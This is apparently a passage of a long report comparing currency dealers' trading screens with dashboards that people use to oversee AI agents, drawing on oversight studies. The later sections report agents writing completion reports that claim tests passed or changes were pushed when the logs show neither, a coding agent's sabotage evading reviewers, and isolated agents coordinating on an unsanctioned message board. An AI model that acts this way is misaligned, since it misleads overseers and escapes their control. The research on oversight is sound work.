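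Thin trading at night probably made the pound's fall worse, though it can't explain what happened in New York at 9.33 in the morning. In data from the days before the fall, BIS found that when the pound's range within a minute grew by 0.0010 dollars, the spread widened by about 0.00003 dollars in the daytime and 0.0002 at night, though both estimates were imprecise. The claim that inexperienced staff made things worse rests on conversations with market participants. These staff had less to spend and knew less about which programs suited a volatile market, but nobody measured how experienced staff would have done that night.

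Trading pauses are another partial explanation. Treasury futures traded without interruption in 2014, so a price can jump and return without a pause. In 2016 the pound had already fallen 1.6 per cent when Chicago first stopped trading. Spreads widened at almost exactly the same moment, and BIS couldn't separate the effect of the pause from that of the fall. The Chicago failure of November 2025, when spreads multiplied because futures and EBS prices were missing, makes it more plausible that the 2016 pause did some harm.

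Dealers and trading firms cut back their quotes in both events, and again on 25 February 2021, when Treasury prices fell sharply shortly after 1 p.m. and mostly recovered within an hour. In *The Treasury Market Flash Event of February 25, 2021*, Federal Reserve economists Aronovich, Dobrev and Meldrum (2021) found a sudden drop in depth and a brief weakening of high-speed quoting, though much less than in the crisis of March 2020. Depth had not fully recovered by early April. When firms quote less, a given sale moves the price further, but someone still has to make that sale. Such withdrawal isn't limited to machines, since BIS notes that prices sometimes jumped, and dealers sometimes stopped quoting, in markets where people traded by voice.

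When sterling fell, many currency dealers stopped trusting the prices they shared and made no bets, whereas the merger traders in the Honeywell case had trusted a shared price too much and made larger bets. It is sensible for a firm to have its program stop quoting when futures prices vanish or spreads elsewhere get too wide. But the firm's quote then vanishes from other firms' screens, and their programs may stop for the same reason. Many institutions told BIS they were content to have withdrawn, although they could have made money by buying pounds at the bottom.

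This is a reasonable account of how shared prices could turn a fall into a collapse, and the official evidence fits it, but none of the investigators measured its effect. To do that, they would have needed to know which firms set their quotes from Chicago futures and whether those firms withdrew sooner than others. BIS couldn't make that comparison because the trading data were anonymous. The American staff knew which firms had traded, but records of orders and trades don't show which prices a dealer or program was using.

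## Does the account still hold when algorithms make the prices?

Knorr Cetina based her account on dealers who typed their own prices. Programs now enter most orders on EBS, and banks match most of their customers' trades internally, where rival dealers can't see them. Dealers may therefore no longer see one market, and the people watching it may no longer be the ones who trade.

### Where currencies trade now

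Every three years the Bank for International Settlements collects figures from more than 1,100 banks and other dealers. According to its *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), currency turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, 27 per cent more than three years earlier and over six times the 1998 figure. The month was unusually busy because American tariff announcements had unsettled the dollar.

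Preliminary figures in BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) put spot trading, the Zurich dealers' business, at about $3 trillion a day. Trades between dealers made up 46 per cent of all turnover. Another $1.2 trillion a day did not help set prices, mostly because it only moved risk between sales desks after a customer had traded.

The BIS survey puts the electronic share of trading at 59 per cent, almost the same as in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market?*, calls this inertia and notes that BIS gave no detailed percentages for the different ways of trading. The survey therefore doesn't show what share goes through EBS and Refinitiv, the two main electronic brokers. But BIS's *Non-visible trading and FX liquidity conditions in April 2025* (2025) reports that trading on such brokers rose only modestly that month, although dealers usually turn to them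 to shed risk when prices are volatile.

Internal matching helps explain this. Suppose that in one hour a bank's clients buy €100 million from it and sell it €80 million. The bank can match the €80 million it bought against €80 million of what it sold, which covers €160 million of the €180 million its clients traded, or 89 per cent. The remaining €20 million might reach an order book, unless another client sells the bank €20 million a few minutes later. BIS puts the actual share matched internally above 80 per cent, so a dealer at another bank sees at most the trades that are left unmatched.

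BIS suggests that internal matching may partly explain why the currency market stayed calm in April 2025. A trade that a bank matches internally puts no immediate pressure on the price other dealers see. Spreads held steady although volatility rose, and trades moved prices much less than they had in March 2020. So the market can work well while each dealer sees only a small part of the trading. But dealers seem to need a shared price more than they need to see one another's trades, since a bank still needs a price at which to match its clients. When EBS and Chicago futures failed together in November 2025, quotes became much worse on platforms that were still working.

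### Two dealers with different best prices

Even the shared price reaches dealers through their own bank's software. Suppose the lowest ask for €5 million is 1.1002 dollars on EBS, 1.1001 on a smaller platform, and 1.1000 in a trading firm's private price stream to a few banks. A dealer whose bank connects to EBS and the smaller platform sees 1.1001. A dealer whose bank also receives the stream sees 1.1000 and pays $500 less. Both displays are correct, and both dealers might call what they see "the market".

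Private streams also exist in US government bonds. MacKenzie and colleagues describe high-frequency trading firms sending prices directly to individual dealers, who can feed them into the Ion aggregator, the main system people use to decide on Treasury trades. A firm can risk offering a better price in a private stream because it knows who is on the other side. In an anonymous order book, a faster rival can trade on the firm's price before the firm can update it.

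The arrangement depends on restraint. One trader at such a firm said that if he took advantage of an outdated price from Goldman Sachs, someone would phone and tell him to "cut it out", and the two sides could amend the trade. Some of his firm's programs switch off automatically when they have made too much money. In Knorr Cetina's terms, this is a pipe between two firms that know each other, though computers send the prices and the result appears on a screen.

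Two large banks with ample credit everywhere can now see different prices because they have different connections and different agreements with trading firms. Differences in credit weakened her statement that all trading floors have identical screens, but this weakens it more.

The BIS survey covers currencies and interest-rate derivatives but not bonds, for which the evidence is older. BIS's *Hanging up the phone* found in 2016 that electronic and automated trading in the most active bonds had reached levels similar to those in shares and currencies, but that riskier corporate bonds lagged behind. The share of automatic trading also varies within one bond market. In May and June 2015, eight of the ten biggest users of BrokerTec, the main order book for Treasuries, were high-frequency firms. The other two, JP Morgan and Barclays, together accounted for only 14 per cent of the ten firms' volume.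 But clients still traded Treasuries with dealers.

### Programs that read the order book

MacKenzie (2014), in *A Sociology of Algorithms*, adds a third arrangement to the two that Knorr Cetina and Preda described. In the oldest, people trade directly with each other. In the next, a computer system matches the orders, but people still enter most of them through a screen, as dealers did on EBS in the 1990s. In the newest, programs also enter most of the orders. MacKenzie drew on interviews with 43 people who practise high-frequency trading and 44 others, and judged that American shares and American and European futures had already reached this stage.

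MacKenzie had interviewed 185 people by the time of *How algorithms interact* (2019), which describes such a market step by step. The exchange's computer sends out a message whenever somebody enters or cancels an order or makes a trade. The message travels through about 100 metres of cable to a trading firm's computer in the same building. A program there updates its own copy of the order book, looks for signs of where the price is going, and may send an order back through the cable.

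One such sign is a weighted count of the waiting orders. MacKenzie gives an example in which orders at the best price count in full, those at the next price count half and those at the third count a quarter. Take a book with bids for $5 million, $8 million and $12 million, and offers of $3 million, $10 million and $6 million, in order from the best price. The count is

bids: 5 + 8/2 + 12/4 = 12

offers: 3 + 10/2 + 6/4 = 9.5

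When demand exceeds supply, a program might predict that the price will rise, and buy. Real programs use more refined versions of this rule, and sophisticated ones give less weight to orders that are likely to be cancelled.

A dealer who looks at the same book and buys because the bids are larger does something similar. MacKenzie points out that programs, like Knorr Cetina's dealers, act on a picture of the whole market and change that picture by acting. In this respect Knorr Cetina's account fits programs quite well.

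The account fits less well on timing. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that market data has to be slowed down for people, because at full speed "you can't see it". The data also doesn't reach everyone at the same moment. Firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's and to use the fastest links between cities. A link that delivers a price a few thousandths of a second early is another pipe, since it benefits only the firms with access to it. People would never notice the difference, but it can determine which program gets the trade.

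### Why currencies and bonds kept their dealers

If faster technology had been enough to bring about the third arrangement everywhere, dealers would have lost their role in currencies and bonds as they did in shares. MacKenzie and colleagues reproduce estimates of how much trading still went through dealers, nearly all of them for 2015:

| Market | Share of trading through dealers |
|---|---|
| US shares | 17% |
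| European shares (2018) | 19% |
| Currencies | 60% |
| US Treasuries | 65% |
| UK government bonds | 90% |
| German government bonds | More than 95% |

They interviewed 321 people to find out why, and attribute much of the difference to governments. In the late 1990s the SEC made it easier to open new electronic order books and forced dealers to display the books' prices when these were better than their own. A single national clearing house processed all share trades, so someone could buy on one system and sell on another. High-frequency firms used the new order books heavily, and the older exchanges had to copy those systems.

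A government has more to lose in the bond market because it is the borrower, and it relies on banks called primary dealers to bid whenever it sells new bonds. If fast trading firms took the profitable business, the banks might stop bidding. Nobody can be sure they would, but officials had little reason to find out. One European regulator said, "The system works, there is no need to change it."

High-frequency firms got into the American inter-dealer market because BrokerTec and its rival eSpeed each feared losing business to the other. The high-frequency firms didn't expand much beyond that market. In 2016 a new company, Direct Match, was about to open an order book on which clients could trade Treasuries without a dealer. It needed a member of the clearing house to process the trades, but the bank that had apparently agreed pulled out about a week before the launch, citing conflicts of interest.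 Direct Match couldn't raise the $25 million it needed to become a member itself, and it never opened.

In Europe the firms didn't even reach the inter-dealer market. When MTS said publicly in 2006 that it was talking to them, dealers threatened to leave the platform. According to one interviewee, several MTS executives lost their jobs over the controversy.

In currencies, the banks kept their position mostly through their own actions. MacKenzie describes new platforms, modelled on the share market's order books, that appeared around 2000. Their founders expected to force the banks to join, but the banks stayed away, and few people wanted to trade where the biggest dealers gave no prices. Investors in one platform replaced its chief executive with someone who "befriended the banks". A high-frequency firm also needs a bank to help settle its currency trades, and can lose access to a platform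 if it profits too much at the banks' expense. One trader said a new platform cut his firm off within two days for being "too predatory".

Banks also obtained the "last look", which lets their slower software refuse a trade. EBS required orders to stay in the book for at least a quarter of a second, and began collecting incoming orders in batches and processing each batch in random order. According to MacKenzie's interviewees, high-frequency firms in currencies responded by switching from accepting other people's prices to posting their own.

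This explanation fits the cases well, but MacKenzie and colleagues offer it as a set of hypotheses, since shares and bonds differ in many other ways. Their interviews are also better evidence about who is allowed to trade where than about what dealers look at. Of the 321 interviewees, 80 had worked for high-frequency firms and only 43 were dealers, brokers or people who traded by hand.

Still, the findings show that markets need not develop from networks to scopes and then to programs. The Treasury market has both an order book full of programs and dealers who answer named clients. Which arrangement prevails depends partly on who has the power to keep others out, which Knorr Cetina's account of screens hardly covers.

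### What dealers watch when software quotes

When software quotes prices to clients, a dealer has to watch the market as well as the software's quotes, the position it has built up, and any warnings of unusual activity.

A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes a design with three layers. At the bottom, fast, predictable programs set prices and trade. Above them, software that learns from results adjusts settings such as timing, within limits. At the top, an AI assistant helps traders start and supervise these programs, and warns them when a program's assumptions no longer hold or when it detects a risk that the models leave out. People decide how to respond. The dealer's view of the market therefore depends partly on which problems the assistant flags.

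An invented example shows why the software's own figures aren't enough. A program that may hold up to €50 million quotes 1.1000 and 1.1001 for euros in dollars. The display shows that it now holds €45 million and is still buying. Many clients may happen to be selling, in which case the dealer can sell some euros or lower both prices to attract buyers. But the program may instead be using an old price. If other dealers are now bidding only 1.0990, clients are selling to the program because it pays too much, and the dealer has to stop it because the bank has already lost $45,000 on the €45 million.

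The position looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the dealer still needs a screen that shows the current market price. The screen has to use a different source from the program's, or both will show the same outdated price.

A program can also stop quoting for reasons unrelated to the market. Trading firms usually set a limit on their total risk, and MacKenzie explains that when one program has bought a lot, the limit may prevent the firm's other programs from buying more. A dealer who sees only that a bid has disappeared might blame a fall in prices or a broken connection.

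The people running a trading program can misread even a huge error. On 1 August 2012, an old program left on one of the servers of the share-trading firm Knight Capital started up by accident. Its tracking of completed orders no longer worked, so it kept sending orders that other firms had already filled. MacKenzie recounts that Knight's staff seem to have first suspected some newly installed software. They removed it from the other servers, which apparently made matters worse. Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

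Knight's staff needed to know what their own software was doing, and they could not have solved the problem by watching share prices more closely. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that people may honestly believe their program is doing one thing when it is doing another, because they are "not measuring it right".

### AI agents on the desk in 2026

Banks have recently begun to use AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little or no human input at each. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that big American banks are using them in trading and in managing the banks' own money. In currencies, Parsons (2026), in *Next-gen FX*, describes how AI models such as Claude help banks build bots that answer requests for quotes quickly and analyse clients in more depth. A model that helps build a quoting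 bot need not set the prices itself, so this is weaker evidence of AI dealing than it may sound.

Clients are automating their side too. *Wheels in motion* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the American fund manager AllianceBernstein has fully automated its currency trading, which the firm says saves time and money. If its software sends a request for prices and a bank's software returns a quote, a trade can take place without anyone on either side reading that quote.

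Most firms have not gone nearly that far with AI. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms use generative AI in their actual business, but that it has little freedom to act alone. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for some time because AI agents could go rogue and personal relationships are valuable. The traders have an interest in believing this, but the experience of the high-frequency firms that had to befriend banks gives some support to their point about relationships.

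Some of their bosses are considering replacing traders with AI agents. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes one who asks whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise. That risk manager would be even less involved in individual prices than a dealer who watches one quoting program.

The risk manager could not approve each trade in advance either. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that it was unrealistic to expect a person to review trading agents' actions at the speed they work. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that the Bank is instead considering "kill switches", which turn an agent off, and "circuit breakers", which pause trading. Someone still has to decide when to press a kill switch, or set the conditions for software to do so.

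### Has the time of the scopic system passed?

Knorr Cetina arguably described a period that began when EBS and Reuters brought dealing onto the screen and ended when programs took over most of it. EBS fitted her definition of a scope better than any other part of the Zurich desk, and programs that read its data without a screen now do most of the trading on EBS.

Knorr Cetina once thought the screens might "go black", because algorithms don't need them, but that didn't happen. Preda and Knorr Cetina record her telling Preda that traders now have sixteen screens instead of six. She calls algorithms "synthetic actors" and the markets they trade in "semi-autonomous". In her view, algorithms still depend on an infrastructure that supplies them with information, so the idea of a scopic system can include them.

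This works for the part of her theory about gathering scattered orders and sending the result to everyone, but not for the part about shared experience. Two programs can receive the same unemployment figure and react to each other's orders, but nothing in MacKenzie's interviews suggests that they have an experience to share. If "scopic system" covers any widely distributed data feed, it no longer explains how strangers come to feel part of one market, which is what she originally used the term to explain.

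The older theory still explains a good deal about the people who remain on the desk. What their displays leave out can even affect which kinds of market succeed. High-frequency firms, which had some of the fastest software in the market, considered setting up "dark pools" for Treasuries. These are markets with hidden order books, and they already existed for shares. The firms generally decided against it, MacKenzie and colleagues report, because the Ion aggregator would not have shown the hidden orders and most traders would have missed them.

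Dealers now also depend on screens to know what their own bank has bought. The Zurich dealer who bought $15 million from his friend in London knew about the purchase because he had typed the price himself, but a dealer whose software has already made 4,000 trades that day has to check a screen.

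## What do dealers' screens suggest about dashboards for overseeing AI agents?

People who oversee AI agents supervise software through a screen, as many dealers now do, though the agents write programs, search the web or fill shopping carts. Researchers have recently begun to study how well people do this. The studies are small, most with 8 to 36 participants, but they give some evidence about which findings on dealers also apply to overseeing AI agents.

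### Engineers who know the seabed through sensors

Other researchers had already taken Knorr Cetina's ideas beyond finance. *Synthetic Situations in the Internet of Things* (Parmiggiani, Monteiro and Østerlie, 2016) applies her "synthetic situation" to offshore oil and gas, where people work on things they never get near. *The nested materiality of environmental monitoring* (Parmiggiani and Monteiro, 2018) reports on a three-year study of how one oil company tried to monitor the marine environment in real time. Norwegian oil reservoirs lie three to five kilometres below the seabed, and engineers know them largely from echoes picked up by underwater microphones. Unmanned installations on the seabed produce more than half of the oil and gas from the Norwegian shelf. Parmiggiani and Monteiro explain that the people who run these installations rely on readings of pressure, temperature, valve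 positions and sand.

Parmiggiani and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all the noise from such readings. They also argue that the display adds to what engineers can know, rather than just giving them a reduced version of being there. The second argument is convincing, since an engineer standing on the seabed could not see the reservoir.

Their boldest claim is that what the algorithms show is the thing under study, rather than a stand-in for a physical object. This has the same weakness as the claim that the market exists only on screen. If a valve sticks while its sensor gives a normal reading, pressure still builds in the pipe. Likewise, when an AI agent deletes a customer's records, they are gone whether or not a dashboard shows the deletion.

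### What an overseer of AI agents sees

The best-studied agents write software. A developer gives a "coding agent" a task, such as adding a search box to a website, and the agent reads and changes files and runs commands until it reports that it has finished. The most basic display is a window of scrolling text. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several agents at once, most often three. They had built "makeshift control rooms" from these windows, usually with one or two extra monitors. Ten kept every agent's window in view, and the other four switched between full screens. To find out whether an agent was still working, some watched for a small spinning symbol to stop. Sometimes they found that an agent had asked a question long before and had done nothing since.

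Long and colleagues then built a dashboard with columns for tasks that are done, running and next. Each running task has a card with a one-line summary of the agent's activity. The card is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) draw the agents as office workers at desks. Each desk opens to show a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, its files and the commands it has run. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for agents that use a web browser, shows the agent's plan, each step, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

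These displays combine the same few elements, which come from different sources:

| Element | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Steps the agent intends to take | The agent, often with changes by the user |
| Step log | Commands, files and web pages | Software that records each action |
| Summary | What the agent did and what resulted | The agent or another AI model |
| Status or alert | Running, finished, stuck or waiting | Fixed rules or an AI model |
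| Request for approval | An action that needs permission | Rules from the user or the product |

Approval rules differ between coding agents. Users of Claude Code list which actions the agent should allow, refuse or ask about, according to Changkun (2026), a personal blog. Users of Cline can approve kinds of action in advance or switch on a "YOLO mode".

Nobody can read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens, or word fragments, per second, while an average adult reads about five. To follow three agents, a person would have to read some twenty times faster than average.

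Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. Dealers, by contrast, watch their screens constantly. The difference may depend on the tasks, since these developers gave agents small jobs that were soon finished. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company as the researchers. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and treat real-time monitoring as one of three main oversight practices, along with steering and auditing afterwards.

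### What overseers caught and missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing on the screen points to them. Thirty-six people who knew some of the programming language Python each had six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and was wrong but passed the check in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

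Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants took some further step after the required check, but often one that couldn't have revealed the error. For example, one task was to work out a customer's balance, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would show nothing wrong, but entering a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would show a balance of $50 instead of zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence like this in 35 cases. They recognised the error in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors without such evidence.

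The overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another. Long and colleagues also cite more worrying results from an experiment with over 100 developers, in which 94 per cent missed sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor had warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, so the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings in 2022 was apparently not unusual.

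People who oversee browser agents miss errors too. For Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all of a website's tuna appetizers | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

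In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser window beside the log showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Half of the people this happened to noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

### Do summaries hide the work behind them?

In the 1990s EBS showed dealers the best bid and ask and hid all the orders behind them. An AI agent's closing report leaves out far more. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions in which agents took 355,942 actions. On average, an agent's report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in its log.

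This figure sounds worse than it is, because it mainly measures how short the reports are, and a report is meant to be shorter than the log. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfect report of that length could cover no more than 4/59, or 7 per cent, of the actions. An agent that truthfully reported reading twenty files would get credit for one.

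The agents' reports were hardly any shorter or vaguer when the work had gone wrong, so an overseer can't treat a thin report as a warning. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

The finding about dealers' screens carries over to this extent, but an overseer can usually open the log, whereas a dealer had no way to look at the hidden orders. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews mostly skimmed, though, and looked more closely only if something seemed wrong.

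An agent's report sometimes conflicts with its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for only 36. Simple matching rules had failed to settle these claims, so the share of unsupported claims in ordinary reports could be quite different. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step. Either report would mislead a developer who didn't check the log.

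### Reading competence into a list of steps

The futures traders at Perkins Silver had to guess a rival's intentions from prices and quantities alone. Overseers of AI agents also infer a good deal from the general look of what an agent did, even though the agent gives written reasons for its actions.

In the next study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged whether an agent's finished answers were right, with the help of one of three summaries. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

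| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence because an agent can go to the right museum's website and copy the wrong price. The flowchart showed the sequence most clearly, and people using it did worst on wrong answers.

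The differences rest on only 23 judgements of wrong answers for each summary, of which nine were correct for the flowchart (39 per cent) and fifteen for the specification (65 per cent). Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a related problem on web pages with manipulative designs, such as default settings that cost the user money. The usual split screen made people divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They concentrated on working out what the agent was doing and were more likely to overlook the manipulative design.

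An agent could in principle mislead its overseer with a false explanation, as a spoofer misleads traders with a false order. But in the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, plausible cover stories accounted for only 22 per cent of the failures, while developers who barely reviewed the code accounted for 67 per cent.

### The agent helps to write the display

Dealers change the prices they are watching when they trade. An agent changes its overseer's display more directly, because it writes the plan and often the summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether reports lean towards what an agent planned when it did something else. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

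repair index = share of the report that matches the plan, in order − share of the report that matches the log, in order

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads two files, changes one, reads another and stops without running the tests. It then reports the change and a test run. Both are in the plan, but only the change is in the log, so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

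Agents' reports didn't generally lean towards their plans; the median lean across 2,327 sessions was zero. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can be above zero only when an agent has left the plan. Some correlation would appear even if agents wrote their reports at random. Agents' claims that they passed tests no agent had run are better evidence that reports can describe work that didn't happen, though they don't show why.

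Checking an agent's plan is a poor substitute for checking its work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found several developers who checked only the plan, but the agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied skipped an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. An alarm for departures from the plan wouldn't help much either, because developers were just as likely to correct the code later when the agent had kept to its plan as when it hadn't.

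Agents can also act where no one has thought to look. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Can several overseers miss the same thing?

The merger traders Beunza and Stark studied took a price as confirmation of their own judgment, although other traders had overlooked the same danger. A team that relies on one summary of an agent's work could make the same mistake, but none of these experiments tested a team using a shared dashboard.

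The aquarium task is the closest comparison, because twelve people separately watched agents do the same calculation. The price also depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed that it didn't. Only two of the twelve noticed, one because they happened to look at the right moment and the other because the software prompted them. More people with the same screen would have been a weak safeguard against this error.

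Agreement between agents can also give false reassurance. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he gave the same instructions to two different agents and was more confident when their answers were similar. Comparing answers is a good way to catch mistakes that only one agent is likely to make, but if both take a price from the same outdated web page, their agreement is no evidence that the price is current.

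Some firms may want an AI model to check the reports instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model judge the 99 claims they had examined by hand. They had found no support for 63 of the claims, but the model accepted 37 of those. Most of the agents in the sessions also ran on Claude models. A model may favour text from its own family, but the researchers didn't test this with a model from another family.

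AI checks can still be useful for simpler questions. Zhao and colleagues gave small agents 98 patient files and asked for 15 documents based on them. After a larger model audited the work once and sent the agents back to it, one agent's completion rate rose from 44 to 78 per cent, and the most capable agent's rose from 92 to 98 per cent. The audit took place only when a separate program found documents missing, and this program checked only whether the documents existed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get an agent to finish its work, but it doesn't show whether a model can recognise bad work.

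### What colleagues might add

A Zurich dealer learned from colleagues about an order for 150 million marks that did not appear on any shared screen. Researchers have mostly studied overseers of AI agents one at a time, so there is hardly any evidence on whether overseers get similar help from the people around them.

Colleagues can at least give an overseer a reason to check an agent's work. In a study by Dhanorkar et al., one developer read and approved every line an agent wrote because he expected to sit in meetings with people whose decisions relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked.

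The room may also be less informative than a trading floor. Dealers can hear a colleague groan, but an agent that has stopped working makes no sound. Even developers who kept all their agents in view sometimes failed to notice that one had stopped while they were absorbed in another window. The blinking yellow card in the dashboard by Long and colleagues partly makes up for this, but it works only for events that the software recognises, while a groan can draw attention to something nobody had planned for.

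### Staying ready to step in

Following the market all morning keeps dealers ready. People who oversee AI agents seldom have that readiness, because they return to finished work that they didn't do or watch and have to piece together what the agents did.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that this slowed review. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another had to spend a good deal of time understanding the agent's code before making a very small change, such as using a different font size.

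In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that people learn to oversee agents more by doing the work themselves than by supervising agents, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

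Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This fits the idea that involvement matters, though correcting an error also takes time. Software that judged overseers by their clicks and keystrokes would miss the most useful part of their work.

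Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but a single success may have been enough to make them careless again. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin, however, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The study's overall rates imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, but the two groups total 13. One more fix among the 11 cases would double the lower rate. Dealers get a milder version of the same reminder all day, because the price keeps moving and callers keep asking for quotes.

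### Where the comparison fails

A dealer who thinks the dollar is too expensive can act on that doubt by selling dollars, and has a profit target and a bonus at stake. An overseer who doubts an agent can only interrupt it, correct it or stop it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent mid-task often failed, so they had to stop it and start again with new instructions.

The running profit or loss on a dealer's screen also shows within seconds whether a new position is making money, though not whether the dealer understood why the price moved. A developer may not learn of an agent's hidden error until weeks later, when a customer complains about a missing refund, or may never learn of it.

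Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants results sooner, showing everyone after three tasks whether their solutions had been right. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors before seeing the results and 51 per cent afterwards, though their average confidence hardly changed. Since everyone got the results, the improvement may have come from practice, but quick feedback is a plausible reason.

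Dealers can use price to compare and add up almost everything they do. A bank can combine thousands of trades into one position, where a mistake like Citigroup's shows up. Someone overseeing ten AI agents has no common unit for their work. Ten green cards mean ten agents have reported finishing, but one may have corrected a spelling mistake and another may have changed how the company charges its customers.

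The most important difference is that an agent's acts have effects off the screen. The EBS failure of November 2025 disrupted trading itself, but the dashboard by Long and colleagues only reads records of what the agents do. If it crashed, the agents would go on changing files. Even if the market exists on screen, the equivalent claim about agents is false, so a dashboard's designer has to worry about its accuracy in a way that EBS's designers did not.

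### Design advice that researchers have tested

Three of the studies compared a new display with an existing way of working:

| Display | Participants | What improved | What did not improve or went unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard by Long and colleagues | 16 | Programming tasks completed per minute, by 63%; most agents in use at once, from 2.3 to 3.3 | Sense of control and success in redirecting agents; nobody had to review code |
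| AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Time per question about an agent's log, from 145 to 90 seconds; correct answers, from 80% to 93% | Ability to spot an agent's mistakes |
| Linked checklist by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Average time to recognise a wrong answer, from 271 to 230 seconds | Correct judgements, 37 of 48 instead of 35 |

These results support putting all the agents' states and questions in one place and making it easy to get from a summary to the log, because people then find things faster and can run more agents. The results are much weaker evidence that a better layout helps people catch errors. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ways of dividing control between person and agent. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, how control was divided affected how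 many problematic actions users were exposed to more than how well they could correct them.

The linked checklist, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed to build on the specification that had done best in their earlier study, even had a harmful effect. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Green ticks may be part of the reason, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't. The researchers wrote these checklists by hand, and a model generating them might do worse.

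The agents in these last experiments ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they aren't necessarily easier to oversee. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that once she knew an agent was doing a good job, she stopped thinking about its work.

### Advice that rests on the comparison with dealers

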